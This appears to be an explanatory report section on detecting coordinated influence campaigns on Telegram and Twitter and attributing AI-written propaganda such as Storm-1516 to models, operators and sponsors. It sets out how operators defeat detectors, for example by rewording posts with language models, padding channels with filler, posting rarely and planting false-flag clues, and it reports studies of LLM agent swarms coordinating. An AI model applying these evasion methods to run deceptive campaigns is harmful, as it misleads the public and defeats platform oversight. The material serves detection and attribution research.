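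The researchers also ran a bot detector on the accounts they had flagged in three case studies. In two of the three, the detector scored most of the flagged accounts as human, so a search only for bots would have missed them.

Finding such groups also tells an investigator which accounts' posts can be pooled for the AI-text detectors described earlier.

### From a shared trace to a cluster

Pacheco and colleagues' method starts with a guess about what the accounts in a campaign have in common. For the invented bank story, the obvious guess is that they share links to the fake newspaper. The investigator records which accounts shared which links and how often, giving less weight to links that everybody shares. The investigator then compares every pair of accounts and connects those that overlap unusually strongly. The connected accounts form clusters, and the investigator reads what the accounts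 in each cluster have posted.

The researchers tried five traces on Twitter data.

| Trace | When two accounts got a tie | What some of the clusters were |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames | They had used the same name at different times | Name hijackers, and six accounts that seemed to raise money from both supporters and opponents of Donald Trump |
| Images | Their overlap in images was in the top 1% | 315 accounts in three clusters, one for the 2019 Hong Kong protests and two against |
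| Hashtags | They posted the same sequence of at least five in a day | 404 accounts using a gun-control app, and a pair promoting an online casino |
| Retweets | Their overlap in retweets was in the top 0.5% | Groups for and against the White Helmets, a Syrian volunteer organisation |
| Timing | Their overlap in 30-minute posting windows was in the top 0.5% | Accounts talking up cryptocurrencies, and ordinary spam |

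Pacheco and colleagues designed the hashtag test expecting operators to paraphrase their posts with a language model such as GPT-2. They reasoned that the paraphrases would probably keep the same hashtags, because a campaign uses hashtags to reach a particular audience.

Three of these tests keep only the strongest ties. This is weaker than showing that a tie is stronger than chance would produce, because there is a top 1% of ties even on a platform where nobody is coordinating. The researchers proposed a better test for future work, which would randomly shuffle the links between accounts and traces many times and count how often an equally strong tie appears.

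Strict thresholds matter because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of accounts. Among 100,000 accounts there are about 5 billion pairs, so a coincidence that affects one pair in a million would produce 5,000 false ties. The amount of computing required is also a problem. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, reviewed 125 papers and found that some analysed as little as 1% of their data.

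### Measuring a tie

Counting matching posts favours busy accounts. Two news channels that cover the same war will publish many similar posts without any arrangement between them. One remedy is to divide the number of matches by a kind of average of the two channels' output:

w = c / √(n₁n₂)

Here c is the number of matching posts, and n₁ and n₂ are the two channels' total posts. Suppose two campaign channels publish 14 posts each and 4 of them match. Their tie is 4/√(14 × 14), or 0.29. Two news channels with 200 posts each and 10 matches have a tie of 10/200, or 0.05. The news channels have more matches, but a much larger proportion of the campaign channels' posts match.

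An operator could exploit this formula by padding the two campaign channels with ordinary posts. If each channel reaches 200 posts this way, their tie falls to 0.02, below that of the news channels, while they keep all their campaign posts. A model can write the filler for a fraction of a cent.

### The TeleTwin test

On a real platform, nobody has a complete list of the accounts in a campaign, so nobody can count how many a detector misses. In *TeleTwin* (October 2026), Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided this problem by inventing campaign channels and adding them to copies of real Telegram data, without posting anything on Telegram itself. The data consisted of 1.07 million messages that 195 public channels posted between March and August 2025, a period that included the war between Iran and Israel.

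Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 channels. Each channel imitated the style of a real one and published ten ordinary posts a day about the news as cover. In most campaigns, it also published four posts a day that pushed a fictional story, such as a made-up relief group diverting aid convoys. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B wrote the posts. The researchers varied the wording, language, timing, links and number of posts to make 20 kinds of campaign, and generated each kind three times.

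They tested five detectors, which looked for:

- identical text within an hour
- the same link within an hour
- posts in the same two-minute slots more often than the channels' activity would predict
- similar words within six hours
- similar meaning within six hours

The meaning detector converted each post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings got similar lists even if one was in English and the other in Russian. The detectors that compared pairs used the tie formula above and scored each channel by adding up its five strongest ties.

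The table gives the AUC (0.5 is random guessing) for seven kinds of campaign with ten channels each. The last column gives the average number of campaign channels among the ten channels that the meaning detector ranked most suspicious.

| Campaign | Identical text | Same link | Timing | Similar words | Similar meaning | Guilty channels in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied text, posted together | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
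| The same, with a link | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Reworded, posted together | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Reworded, spread over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Reworded, half in Russian, spread out | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 10 |
| Reworded, spread out, vague claims, one a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 |
| In each channel's own voice, spread out, vague claims, one a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.3 |

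The detectors for text, links and timing each worked only against the habit they were designed to catch. With almost no effort or expense, an operator with a language model can reword every post, spread the posts over an afternoon and leave out the link. Identical-text detection then does slightly worse than guessing, probably because some ordinary channels copy each other and the campaign channels no longer do.

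Similarity of meaning still identified the campaign channels despite all of this, including translation, as long as each channel pushed the story four times a day. It failed in practice when they pushed it only once a day. Even with an AUC of 0.94, about 6% of the ordinary channels outrank a typical campaign channel. The base-rate problem applies here too, because 6% of up to 195 ordinary channels is about 12, enough to fill the top ten.

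The tie formula helps explain the difference. A busy channel has 4 campaign posts out of 14. If each matches one post in every other campaign channel, the channel's five strongest ties add up to about 1.43. A quiet channel has 1 campaign post out of 11, so the same total is about 0.45. In a week of real data without any campaign, the median channel's total was 0.14, and a tenth of channels had totals above 0.44. The quiet campaign's channels are therefore hard to distinguish from the ordinary channels that most resemble one another.

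These campaigns were probably easier to catch than some real ones. The channels were only two weeks old, they did not change tactics when a detector found them, and their cover posts all drew on the same headlines. Ten cover posts a day is also modest. By the same calculation, a channel that hid its 4 campaign posts among 45 others would score about 0.41, no better than the quiet campaign.

### Who gets wrongly accused

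An investigator could catch quiet campaigns by lowering the threshold, but this would lead to more false accusations. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's threshold so that it caught 80% of the campaign channels, then counted the real channels it also flagged. The meaning detector flagged at most 0.3% of real channels for the busy campaigns, but 16.6% for the quiet campaign in which each channel used its own voice.

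Those errors were spread unevenly across political camps. The detector flagged 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 29% of channels collecting open-source reports about the war, 27% of channels aligned with Iran and 16% of pro-Russian channels. It flagged 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones.

The pattern of flagged channels changed with the detector. During the Iran–Israel war, the similar-words detector flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of the Palestinian and Arab ones. With so few Israeli channels, the exact percentages mean little. The channels seem to have been flagged for their habits rather than their opinions. Outlets that relay the same news agencies or echo the same officials publish similar posts all day. But if one political camp relies on such outlets more than another, a platform that removed every flagged channel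 would silence that camp more, even if it didn't intend to.

### When models write the background too

The study is named after its simulation of part of the Telegram network, a "digital twin". A single Qwen model simulated 100 real channels, using examples of each channel's own posts as a guide. It processed real messages from 20 official and state-media channels and selected what to post or forward. The simulation was realistic in some respects. Its daily volume of posts about the conflict had a correlation of 0.86 with the real volume. Posting also increased at the outbreak of war without any instruction to do so, although it rose 2.2-fold, compared with 10.6-fold in the real network.

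When the researchers placed campaigns inside this simulation, every detector failed. The meaning detector had found the reworded campaign perfectly in the real data, but its AUC in the simulation was between 0.57 and 0.61. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the 120 innocent ones.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis mainly blame the simulated background channels, which sounded alike because they all reacted to the same news in the style of the same model. Their median similarity score was 6.1, compared with 0.14 for their real counterparts. (A score can be this high because one post can match many others.) These innocent channels therefore already resembled a campaign by the detector's measure. The campaign channels also published about 45 cover posts a day, which weakened the ties between them. The researchers consider this the smaller cause, though the arithmetic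 above suggests that it could have hidden the campaign even among real channels.

When the researchers let the innocent channels see the reworded campaign's posts, 15 of them restated the campaign's story in their own words, in 46 posts in one run and 31 in the other. The detector then flagged 11 of the 15, so it can mistake a channel that repeats a false story in good faith for one of the channels that invented it.

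The researchers warn that real platforms could become harder to police in the same way as more ordinary users write with AI. This is plausible, but the simulation exaggerates the effect. Real users use different models, instructions and news sources, and many still write for themselves. A firmer conclusion is that researchers can't trust a detector's results from a simulation until they have checked that the simulation's innocent accounts are as varied as real ones.

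### Will AI swarms escape?

Schroeder and colleagues argue in their *Science* paper that AI swarms, the networks of adaptive personas described earlier, could evade methods like these. Detection relies on accounts being suspiciously alike, but a swarm can give each persona its own face, slang and posting rhythm. The argument carries some weight because Filippo Menczer, one of the paper's authors, helped to develop the method it criticises.

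The same paper nevertheless recommends continuous monitoring for coordination as the first line of defence. Monitoring is meant to make campaigns more expensive to run and more likely to be discovered, though the paper does not claim it will stop every swarm and predicts that operators will respond by training swarms to imitate real grassroots movements. The paper also favours judging behaviour over content, because a platform can then remove fake networks without deciding which political claims are true.

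A writer in Stuff (2026) whose laboratory designs such detectors is more hopeful. The agents share an objective even when they look different, and the writer argues that this often shows in their timing, how they move through a network and how their stories develop.

A simulation in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) gives this view some support. The researchers put 10 campaign agents on an artificial social network with 40 agents modelled on real Twitter users, and instructed the campaign agents to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. When the campaign agents weren't told who else was working for the campaign, 82% of the posts they re-shared still came from one another, compared with about 18% if they had picked accounts at random. When they were told, the share rose to 96%. Regular meetings to vote on strategy added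 little.

Orlando and colleagues conclude that AI agents can coordinate without human guidance. The loosest version of their experiment is the best evidence for this, because the prompt for the teammate version included explicit instructions to coordinate, according to the appendix. The experiment was also small, with one model and three runs of each version.

The campaign agents' coordination was easy to see. Their posts had an average similarity of 0.89 to 0.91, compared with about 0.62 for the other agents, and they re-shared the same posts much more often than the others. Some of that gap comes from the design, since the campaign agents all had the same candidate to praise while the others were split between two political sides. More importantly, nobody had asked the campaign agents to hide their coordination, so the result cannot show what traces a careful operator would leave.

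Evidence from real accounts suggests that many operators still leave plenty of signs of coordination. Two Six Technologies found that only 10% of posts in the pro-Russian and pro-Chinese networks it tracked on X in 2026 contained original content. A small set of pro-Russian accounts with tens of thousands of followers wrote much of what the rest reposted. Unlike a reworded copy, a repost links to the original, so Pacheco and colleagues' retweet test should work as well on these networks as it did in 2020. Two Six's models found 83% of the inauthentic accounts in its tests, but the firm left out accounts that post only about another country's domestic politics, which a patient swarm would most resemble.

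The evidence supports part of the *Science* argument. Operators can already defeat the older text, link and timing tests at almost no cost. But if they post one message often through a group of accounts, a detector that analyzes the meaning of posts can still find the group, at least while people write most of the surrounding posts. If they post the message rarely or mix it with a lot of other material, current methods either miss the accounts or flag many innocent ones. No one has tested these methods on a real autonomous swarm, because researchers have not yet confirmed that one is operating at scale.

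An operator who posts less to avoid detection also spreads less of the message. A channel that drops from four campaign posts a day to one delivers a quarter as many, and most campaigns already struggle to find an audience. The operator loses much less by posting rarely in a small community. The fake retired teacher in the savers' group needs to mention her crowded bank branch only once, and one remark in six months gives a detector no pattern to match.

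Combining several kinds of evidence may help, but it can also mislead. *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) scored six Telegram channels on variety of vocabulary, bursts of activity, shared phrases and similarity of meaning. The pro-Kremlin channel Rybar scored high on similarity of meaning but came last overall for every event examined. It publishes in Russian, which gave it a varied vocabulary and almost no phrases in common with the English-language channels. The researchers take this as proof that no single measure is enough. It also shows that a combined score can hide a useful clue when channels publish in different languages.

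### Real movements coordinate too

None of these methods shows why accounts act alike. The largest cluster in Pacheco and colleagues' hashtag test consisted of people who had let an app tweet at President Trump about deaths from gun violence. Two other accounts shared an animal-welfare group's list of endorsed candidates. Both groups were coordinated without necessarily deceiving anyone about who they were.

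Strangers reacting to the same news can look coordinated. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* uses Twitter data from the 2019 British election. A similarity method had labelled some of the accounts as coordinated, but the paper does not call them inauthentic because the data do not show whether they were genuine.

To decide when accounts are suspiciously similar, researchers need to know how similar genuine supporters usually are. Mannocci and colleagues found that almost nobody has measured this. Most studies in their review concern harmful, inauthentic and organised campaigns, and none examines coordination that is harmless, authentic and spontaneous. They also warn that detection tools could be used to silence minorities.

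### Few confirmed examples

Researchers also need confirmed campaigns to test a detector on. These come mainly from sets of accounts that platforms have removed and then published. Mannocci and colleagues note that these sets usually cover one platform and one style of campaign. Most of the research concerns Twitter. The sets also include only campaigns that someone caught, so a detector can score well on them and still miss every campaign that uses better methods.

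One useful collection includes both campaign accounts and control accounts, which discussed the same subjects at the same time but were not part of the operation. *Optimal and heuristic strategies* drew 19 networks from it. After filtering, campaign accounts made up 140 of 275 accounts in a Spanish network and 7 of 10,141 in a Russian one. A detection threshold that works well on the Spanish network could produce almost only false alarms on the Russian one.

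Campaigns that use several platforms are even harder to detect. Organisers might plan an attack in a private chat group and carry it out in the comments under a video, so an investigator who sees only the comments misses the planning. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues describe WhatsApp as an important channel for political organising in Ghana, Nigeria and Zimbabwe. Outside researchers can't collect private WhatsApp messages the way they collect public posts on Telegram.

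### Access to platform data

Public posts have become harder to obtain as well. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) notes that Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and that Meta closed its monitoring tool CrowdTangle in 2024. She has a stake in the question because she works for a British taskforce on data access, but both closures are publicly documented. They have also changed which platforms researchers study. Antonakaki and Ioannidis chose Telegram and Reddit for their earlier study partly because X had become too restrictive.

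The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some of this data. Article 40 covers platforms and search engines with more than 45 million users in the EU. Researchers can request public data, and those vetted by a national regulator can also request unpublished data to study risks to society, including risks to elections. Bruns (2026) says in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* that about 25 services are covered and that the access rules are helpful but imperfect.

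The European Commission added Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT to the list in August 2026, classing ChatGPT as a search engine, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*. X, TikTok and Meta's platforms were already on it. Regulators are still introducing researchers to the system. Hunsky (2026), in *AKOS*, announced that Slovenia's communications regulator would hold an information session on 2 December.

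A right to data is of limited use if the platforms decide what counts as data. Neither the Act nor the detailed rules the Commission added later define the word. Annabell (2026), in *Regulating a floating signifier*, argues that platforms use this gap to offer ready-made sets of anonymised totals. Totals may be enough to study how often people see a certain kind of post, but the tie formula requires a record of which account posted what, and when. If a platform reports only that 4,000 accounts shared the bank story on Tuesday, nobody can work out from that total whether forty of them always share the same stories.

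## Tracing a campaign to its model, operator and sponsor

An investigator who finds forty accounts that always share the same stories still has to work out which model wrote the stories, who runs the accounts and who pays for the work. The investigator may find clues to the model in an article's wording, to the operator in server and login records, and to the sponsor in payments or orders. Investigators have looked for the model, operator and sponsor behind Storm-1516, a pro-Russian operation that falsely claimed Ukraine's president had made luxury purchases, but they know far more about some parts of the operation than others.

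### The model behind Storm-1516's French articles

Storm-1516 publishes much of its material through CopyCop, a network of websites that imitate news outlets. Icard and colleagues compared 2,646 French articles from 84 of these sites with 2,385 articles by journalists on similar subjects. Both collections ran from December 2024 to December 2025.

Some of the propaganda still contained text that showed how the operators had made it. The researchers found such text in 238 articles, or 9% of the total, spread across 50 of the 84 sites. In 115 articles it was the model's comments on its own task, in 81 it was a claimed identity, such as an expert with over 30 years of experience, and in 42 it was a switch to English. The counts are approximate because the researchers used another AI model to find this text and did not check its results against human readers' judgments. One of their English examples,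 an invitation to get new posts by email, could also have come from ordinary blogging software.

The most informative leak was a checklist of ten instructions that the model had marked off at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, an associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. The model had to extract a source article, rewrite it in French, change the wording but keep the substance, and leave out any mention of other media. It also had to condemn President Emmanuel Macron, President Zelenskyy and Ukraine's military leaders, dwell on France's economic problems if the source mentioned them, speak well of Vladimir Putin, and add nobody who was not in the source. The resulting article about Maxwell praised Putin's "clear-sighted and objective vision".

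One checklist does not prove that the operators used the same brief everywhere, so Icard and colleagues looked for its effects in the other articles. On average, 11% of sentences in the propaganda articles contained a quotation, compared with 32% in the journalists' articles, which fits an order to leave out other media. Nearly 10% of the propaganda articles shared more than half of their sentences with another article in the collection, compared with 2.5% of the journalists' articles. Human propagandists who recycle text and avoid naming sources might produce similar figures, so these comparisons support the leaks but would be weak evidence on their own.

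The checklist also does not identify the model. To narrow that down, the researchers used a rewriting test called RAIDAR. When someone asks a model to improve a text, the model usually changes machine-written text less than human text, probably because machine-written text is already close to the wording it would have chosen. Seven models each rewrote every article seven times, following prompts such as "Polish this text in French". The researchers scored each rewrite with this formula:

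score = 1 − lev(t₁, t₂) / max(|t₁|, |t₂|)

Here t₁ is the original, t₂ is the rewrite, and |t₁| and |t₂| are their lengths in characters. The Levenshtein distance, lev, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. An unchanged text scores 1. If a model changes "The bank is closed" to "The bank has closed", the distance is 2 and the longer sentence has 19 characters, so the score is 1 − 2/19, or about 0.89.

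Insikt Group, the research team of the security company Recorded Future, had already named three Llama 3 models as the most likely candidates. It believed that the operators ran the models themselves. Two of the three were versions altered to stop them refusing requests. Icard and colleagues tested those three models and four others that nobody suspected.

| Rewriting model | Family | Suspected beforehand? | Did it change the propaganda less than the journalists' articles? |
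|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Dolphin | Llama 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Lexi | Llama 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | No | Yes, by the widest margin |
| Zephyr | Mistral | No | Yes |
| Qwen2 7B | Qwen | No | No significant difference |
| Gemma 2 9B | Gemma | No | No, it changed the propaganda more |

The results for all three Llama models were consistent with that family having written the articles, but so were the results for both Mistral models. RAIDAR's developers built it to distinguish machine text from human text, and a model can pass the test merely because it resembles the one that wrote the articles. Mistral would be the most likely source if the size of the difference were the only evidence. The operators may have used both families, one of them, or a model outside the seven whose style is close to both. The case for Llama 3 therefore still depends heavily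 on Insikt Group's earlier work. Testing more models would help, but each test took an average of 95 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

### The operator behind 70 news sites

Running dozens of websites leaves traces beyond the text itself. Anthropic used several of these to link about 70 fake news sites, which it attributed to the French advertising agency LKM Company. The sites published near-identical articles within three minutes of each other. The operators had registered the domains from France within ten weeks in mid-2025, and most of the about 250 fake accounts that commented on the sites' posts were created in June and July of that year. The sites also ran on shared hosting behind a single deployment, meaning one installation of the software that served them, and its identifier tied them all to one Claude account.

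Each of these clues is weaker alone than it looks. Two newsrooms that subscribe to the same news agency may both post its story automatically as it arrives, so they are more likely to publish within three minutes of each other than the roughly 1 in 240 chance for two sites that each publish at a random time of day. Thousands of unrelated people register domains in any ten weeks, and a large hosting company serves many unrelated customers. The clues are stronger together, because an innocent explanation for one doesn't explain the others. Independent newsrooms with the same agency feed, for example, would have no reason to share a deployment identifier.

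The evidence that one operator ran the sites is therefore strong. The evidence that this operator was LKM Company is harder to judge, because Anthropic did not publish what linked the Claude account to the agency. Payment details or a company email address would be convincing, but outsiders do not know whether Anthropic had either.

The evidence does not show who the agency's clients were. Anthropic found that most of the fake accounts that first followed the network on X had ties to the Democratic Republic of Congo, and that an account calling itself a Congolese civilian "digital army" followed several of the network's outlets. These links fit a client with a stake in the conflict with Rwanda, but that client could be a ministry, a mining company or a rich supporter. Anthropic found no evidence that any government had directed the work.

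### A traffic light in the wrong language

An apparent translation error was one clue to the origin of the International Burke Institute, the supposed Israeli think tank. An article on its website referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call an alliance of Social Democrats, Free Democrats and Greens the traffic-light coalition because the parties' colours are red, yellow and green. "Svetofor" means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, so OpenAI concluded that the article had probably been machine-translated from a Slavic original.

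The word is good evidence of the article's original language, but weaker evidence of who ran the institute. Of 36 articles sampled from the website, 34 were copies of other people's work, so the operators could have copied this one too. Israel also has a large Russian-speaking minority, so a Slavic-language author would fit the institute's cover story.

OpenAI had better evidence in its own records. The people promoting the institute wrote their prompts in Russian, used VPNs to get around OpenAI's block on users in Russia, and told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic signs that they were Russian. OpenAI judged that their accounts very likely originated in Russia. It did not determine the role of a few real people in Israel who seemed to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. They could have been organisers, or they could have been unaware of whom they were working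 for, like the researchers Dark Clark employed. The institute issued a statement disputing press coverage of OpenAI's findings, but the Council on Foreign Relations notes that the statement had no person's name on it and that the institute lists no founder or leader.

### Frameworks for naming a sponsor

Investigators rarely have a contract or an order that proves who sponsored a campaign, so they combine weaker evidence. Much later work follows the framework in Pamment and Smith's *Attributing Information Influence Operations* (2022). It divides evidence into technical traces, behaviour, and context, which includes a campaign's content, timing and likely beneficiaries. Pamment and Smith also consider who holds the evidence.

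| Evidence | Public | Held by companies | Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | Website ownership, internet addresses, business ties | Login and account-creation records | Intercepted signals, company data obtained by warrant |
| Behavioural | Posting patterns, shares, links between accounts | The same, including private accounts and groups | Intercepts and informants that reveal messages or payments |
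| Contextual | Themes, language, political timing, who benefits | Comparison with campaigns the company removed earlier | Secret political assessments |

Pamment and Smith add a legal and ethical assessment of whether naming someone is proportionate and what consequences it might have. Investigators may withhold a sound attribution because publishing it would expose an informant or risk a libel suit.

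*Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) tested the framework on real cases, including a campaign that portrayed Ukraine's leaders as corrupt. Monitoring of Ukraine's digital space between July and December 2023 found more than 130,000 posts about corruption, and analysts picked out 86 incidents as probable parts of coordinated operations. The technical evidence included 462 Russian-affiliated sources and 223 bots that a commercial monitoring platform had identified. Some accounts posed as Ukrainian, and a group called the Digital Army of Russia issued instructions on what to post. The stories matched Russian state messaging and surged around events such as Zelenskyy's visit to the United States that December.

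The investigators had no contracts or payment records, but they concluded with at least 80% confidence that the campaign was "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia. Those terms come from Jason Healey's ten-step scale for cyberattacks, which runs from states that try to stop an attack to states that carry one out themselves. In a state-shaped operation, other people are in control and the state gives some support, while in a state-coordinated one the state also coordinates them, often covertly. Calling the campaign "state-ordered" would have required evidence of direct command. The weaker claim is easier to support, but the difference may be lost in a newspaper headline.

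Confidence levels can be just as easy to misread, because scales differ. Smith and colleagues show that a 70% probability counts as "high confidence" on Microsoft's scale but only "medium" on that of STIX, a common format for exchanging threat data. They recommend that investigators give a numerical range, list the kinds of evidence behind it and acknowledge any gaps in that evidence. They also found that robust attributions needed independent indicators from at least two of the three categories.

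### Who paid for Storm-1516

VIGINUM, the French state agency that monitors foreign digital interference, groups incidents into an "information manipulation set", a collection of behaviours, tools and tactics that probably belong to the same actor. EU DisinfoLab (2026) reports that VIGINUM agreed on this model with the EU's diplomatic service. A payment or careless login found in one operation can then help explain the others, but an imitator's operation could also end up in the set, along with its misleading clues.

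VIGINUM analysed 77 operations by one such set, Storm-1516, up to March 2025 and found that it had been active since at least August 2023. In its findings, VIGINUM named John Mark Dougan, a former American police officer living in Russia, and people from the circles of the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin and the nationalist thinker Alexander Dugin. It also had information on Yury Khoroshenky, a possible officer in Unit 29155 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Others had publicly accused him of financing and coordinating the operation. VIGINUM concluded that Storm-1516 met the criteria for foreign digital interference, a more cautious claim than that the GRU ran it. By September 2026, DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) was describing the operation as publicly attributed to Russian military intelligence.

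In November 2026, hackers published data from Dougan's devices, giving outsiders a rare chance to check such conclusions against internal documents. The German newsroom CORRECTIV examined the data. Hock (2026), in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“*, reports that the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Russian think tank with ties to the government, had financed Dougan's activity. In 2022 and 2023, an associate named Yuri Khoroshevsky regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running his fake websites. VIGINUM apparently refers to the same man as Khoroshenky.

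The leak is good evidence that the think tank paid Dougan, but it supports the link to the GRU less directly, because the evidence that Khoroshevsky belongs to Unit 29155 comes from earlier media reports. Many of the payments may also have been for websites that predate Storm-1516, whose earliest known activity dates from August 2023. Even a payment for a Storm-1516 website wouldn't show that the payer ordered a particular story.

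Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, investigated the same hacked archive for the Russian outlet The Insider. A misreading is less likely when two newsrooms have examined the documents, but their reports are not fully independent evidence, because a file altered by the hackers could mislead both.

### What secret intelligence adds

An intelligence agency might fill the remaining gap with an intercepted order or an informant inside the GRU, but the public would probably learn only the conclusion. Pamment and Smith note that 40% of the pages in the Mueller report on Russian interference in the 2016 US election contained redactions. Redactions covered 46% of the section on influence operations, a larger share than in the chapters on hacking or on decisions to prosecute.

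Withholding evidence can make a strong case look weak or protect a weak case from criticism. Smith and colleagues suggest that governments say when a conclusion rests on secret sources, without describing those sources. Readers would then know why the public evidence seems thin, but they still could not check the rest. They would have to judge the statement by the government's past accuracy and what it stands to gain.

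Agencies can also soften an attribution for political reasons. According to press reports that Pamment and Smith cite, the EU's diplomatic service toned down a 2020 report on Covid-19 disinformation after pressure from Beijing. An agency's failure to name a country is therefore poor evidence that the country did nothing.

### How much several clues are worth

Suppose investigators of the invented bank story think there is a 20% chance that Russian operators were behind it. They then find a phrase that looks like a literal translation from Russian, a posting schedule that matches Moscow office hours, and a domain bought from a seller that Russian campaigns often use. How sure should they now be?

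The answer depends on each clue's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the clue is in Russian campaigns than in others. The investigators convert their starting probability into odds, so 20% becomes 1 to 4, or 0.25. They then multiply the odds by each ratio and convert the result, x, back into a probability with the formula x/(1 + x). The table uses ratios of 5, 4 and 3.

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability of Russian operators |
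|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 20% |
| Odd phrase (ratio 5) | 1.25 | 56% |
| Office hours (ratio 4) | 5 | 83% |
| Domain seller (ratio 3) | 15 | 94% |

Multiplying is correct only if the clues are independent, meaning that finding one does not make another more likely, either among Russian campaigns or among others. Suppose somebody read a published report on a Russian campaign and copied the campaign's phrasing, posting hours and choice of domain seller. Investigators would then have only one clue, a resemblance to that campaign. If that resemblance is five times as common among Russian campaigns as among others, the probability that the new campaign is Russian is 56%. Counting the resemblance as three clues would wrongly raise that probability to near certainty.

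Evidence from two different categories may not be independent. In the Ukrainian corruption case, the stories matched Russian state messaging, state outlets amplified them, and they peaked at moments that mattered to Moscow. An unpaid enthusiast who followed Russian television could produce all three patterns. The instructions from the Digital Army of Russia are more useful evidence because merely sharing the Kremlin's opinions would not produce them. Palmertz, who helped update the framework, likewise bases it on cross-checking different evidence rather than on single indicators.

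The RAIDAR results have the same problem. Dolphin and Lexi are modified versions of Llama 3, so three passes by Llama models are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. One of the three families that nobody suspected also passed. If a third of uninvolved families pass, a pass has a likelihood ratio of at most about 3, but three families are far too few to estimate that ratio well.

### False flags and missing accents

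A false flag is a clue that an operator plants to make somebody else look guilty. Pamment and Smith warn that asking who benefits from a campaign can mislead, because operators can design it to look like another actor's work. In a well-known hacking case, the malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics carried a forged technical marker that pointed to North Korea, but American prosecutors later charged officers of Russia's GRU with the attack.

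Planting is a problem even when it is uncommon, and AI translation makes the problem worse. The next table is for a case where the investigators have found only the odd phrase in the bank story and again start from a 20% chance that the operators are Russian. All the rates are invented.

| Situation | Russian campaigns with such a phrase | Other campaigns with one by accident | Other campaigns that plant one | Likelihood ratio | Probability of Russian operators |
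|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody plants clues | 50% | 10% | 0% | 5 | 56% |
| Some operators plant clues | 50% | 10% | 10% | 2.5 | 38% |
| Some plant clues, and AI removes four in five accidental errors | 10% | 2% | 10% | 0.83 | 17% |

In the last row, finding the Russian phrase slightly lowers the probability that the operators are Russian. AI has removed most of the accidental phrases but none of the planted ones, so a larger share of those that remain are planted. The absence of a phrase also becomes uninformative. It would lower the probability from 20% to 12% in the first row, but would leave it at about 20% in the last.

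The Council on Foreign Relations observes that AI let the Burke Institute's operators promote it in several languages without the mistakes that used to expose such campaigns. But AI corrects only the text that operators run through it. OpenAI's models had not written the article that mentioned the "Svetofor coalition", and a Telegram channel linked to the operation, posing as an American outlet, promised readers a "totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". The request to hide Russian traits also became evidence, because OpenAI had a record of it.

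Investigators should give more weight to clues that are hard to fake. Anyone can add a Russian word to an article or schedule posts for Moscow office hours in a few minutes. It would be much harder to forge two years of correspondence and payment records that match what banks and hosting companies have on file.

### Who can see what

No single organisation has all the evidence, and each has its own reasons to publish some of it and keep the rest private.

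| Observer | What it sees best | What it usually misses | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company | Prompts, uploaded files and account details, often before publication | The audience, the client's payments, work done with other models | It chooses which cases to publish and wants to look vigilant |
| Social media platform | Logins, private groups, links between accounts | Drafting, and activity on other platforms | Naming a government may cost it access to a market |
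| State | Intercepts, informants, records obtained by warrant | Campaigns that are not a security priority | Diplomacy and secrecy affect what it says |
| Outside researcher | Public posts, websites, registrations, leaked files | Logins, prompts and private messages | Many depend on companies for tips and data |

Outside researchers often start from a company's conclusion, which makes them a less independent check on the companies. In 2022, Pamment and Smith reviewed 59 reports on influence operations. In 26 of them, the researchers repeated somebody else's attribution, and in another 10 they added their own evidence to one. They made their own attribution in only 19. These proportions may have changed since. Platforms would tell a few trusted teams about an upcoming removal and point them to public examples, without sharing the technical data behind the decision. In one case, the analysis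 firm Graphika said it could not verify a platform's attribution to Russian military intelligence. When a platform and a research team name the same culprit, a reader may therefore be counting the same evidence twice.

Meta's work on the Burke Institute is a better example of corroboration. After reviewing information from OpenAI, Meta disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram and found that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on real academic websites. Meta's findings are not fully independent, because OpenAI's tip started the inquiry. But Meta can see logins and account links that OpenAI cannot, and these could have contradicted OpenAI's findings.

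AI companies benefit from their reports, and readers should allow for this. OpenAI ends its account of the Burke Institute by observing that operators' use of AI can expose the wider operation. That was true in this case, but saying so also suits a company whose product the operators used. A company might also look less closely at an important customer. Pamment and Smith cite a similar claim about Facebook, that its investigators gave priority to the United States, western Europe and adversaries such as Russia and Iran. Anthropic has published a case implicating officials of the United Arab Emirates, a rich country and a potential customer, which is some evidence against this suspicion about Anthropic.

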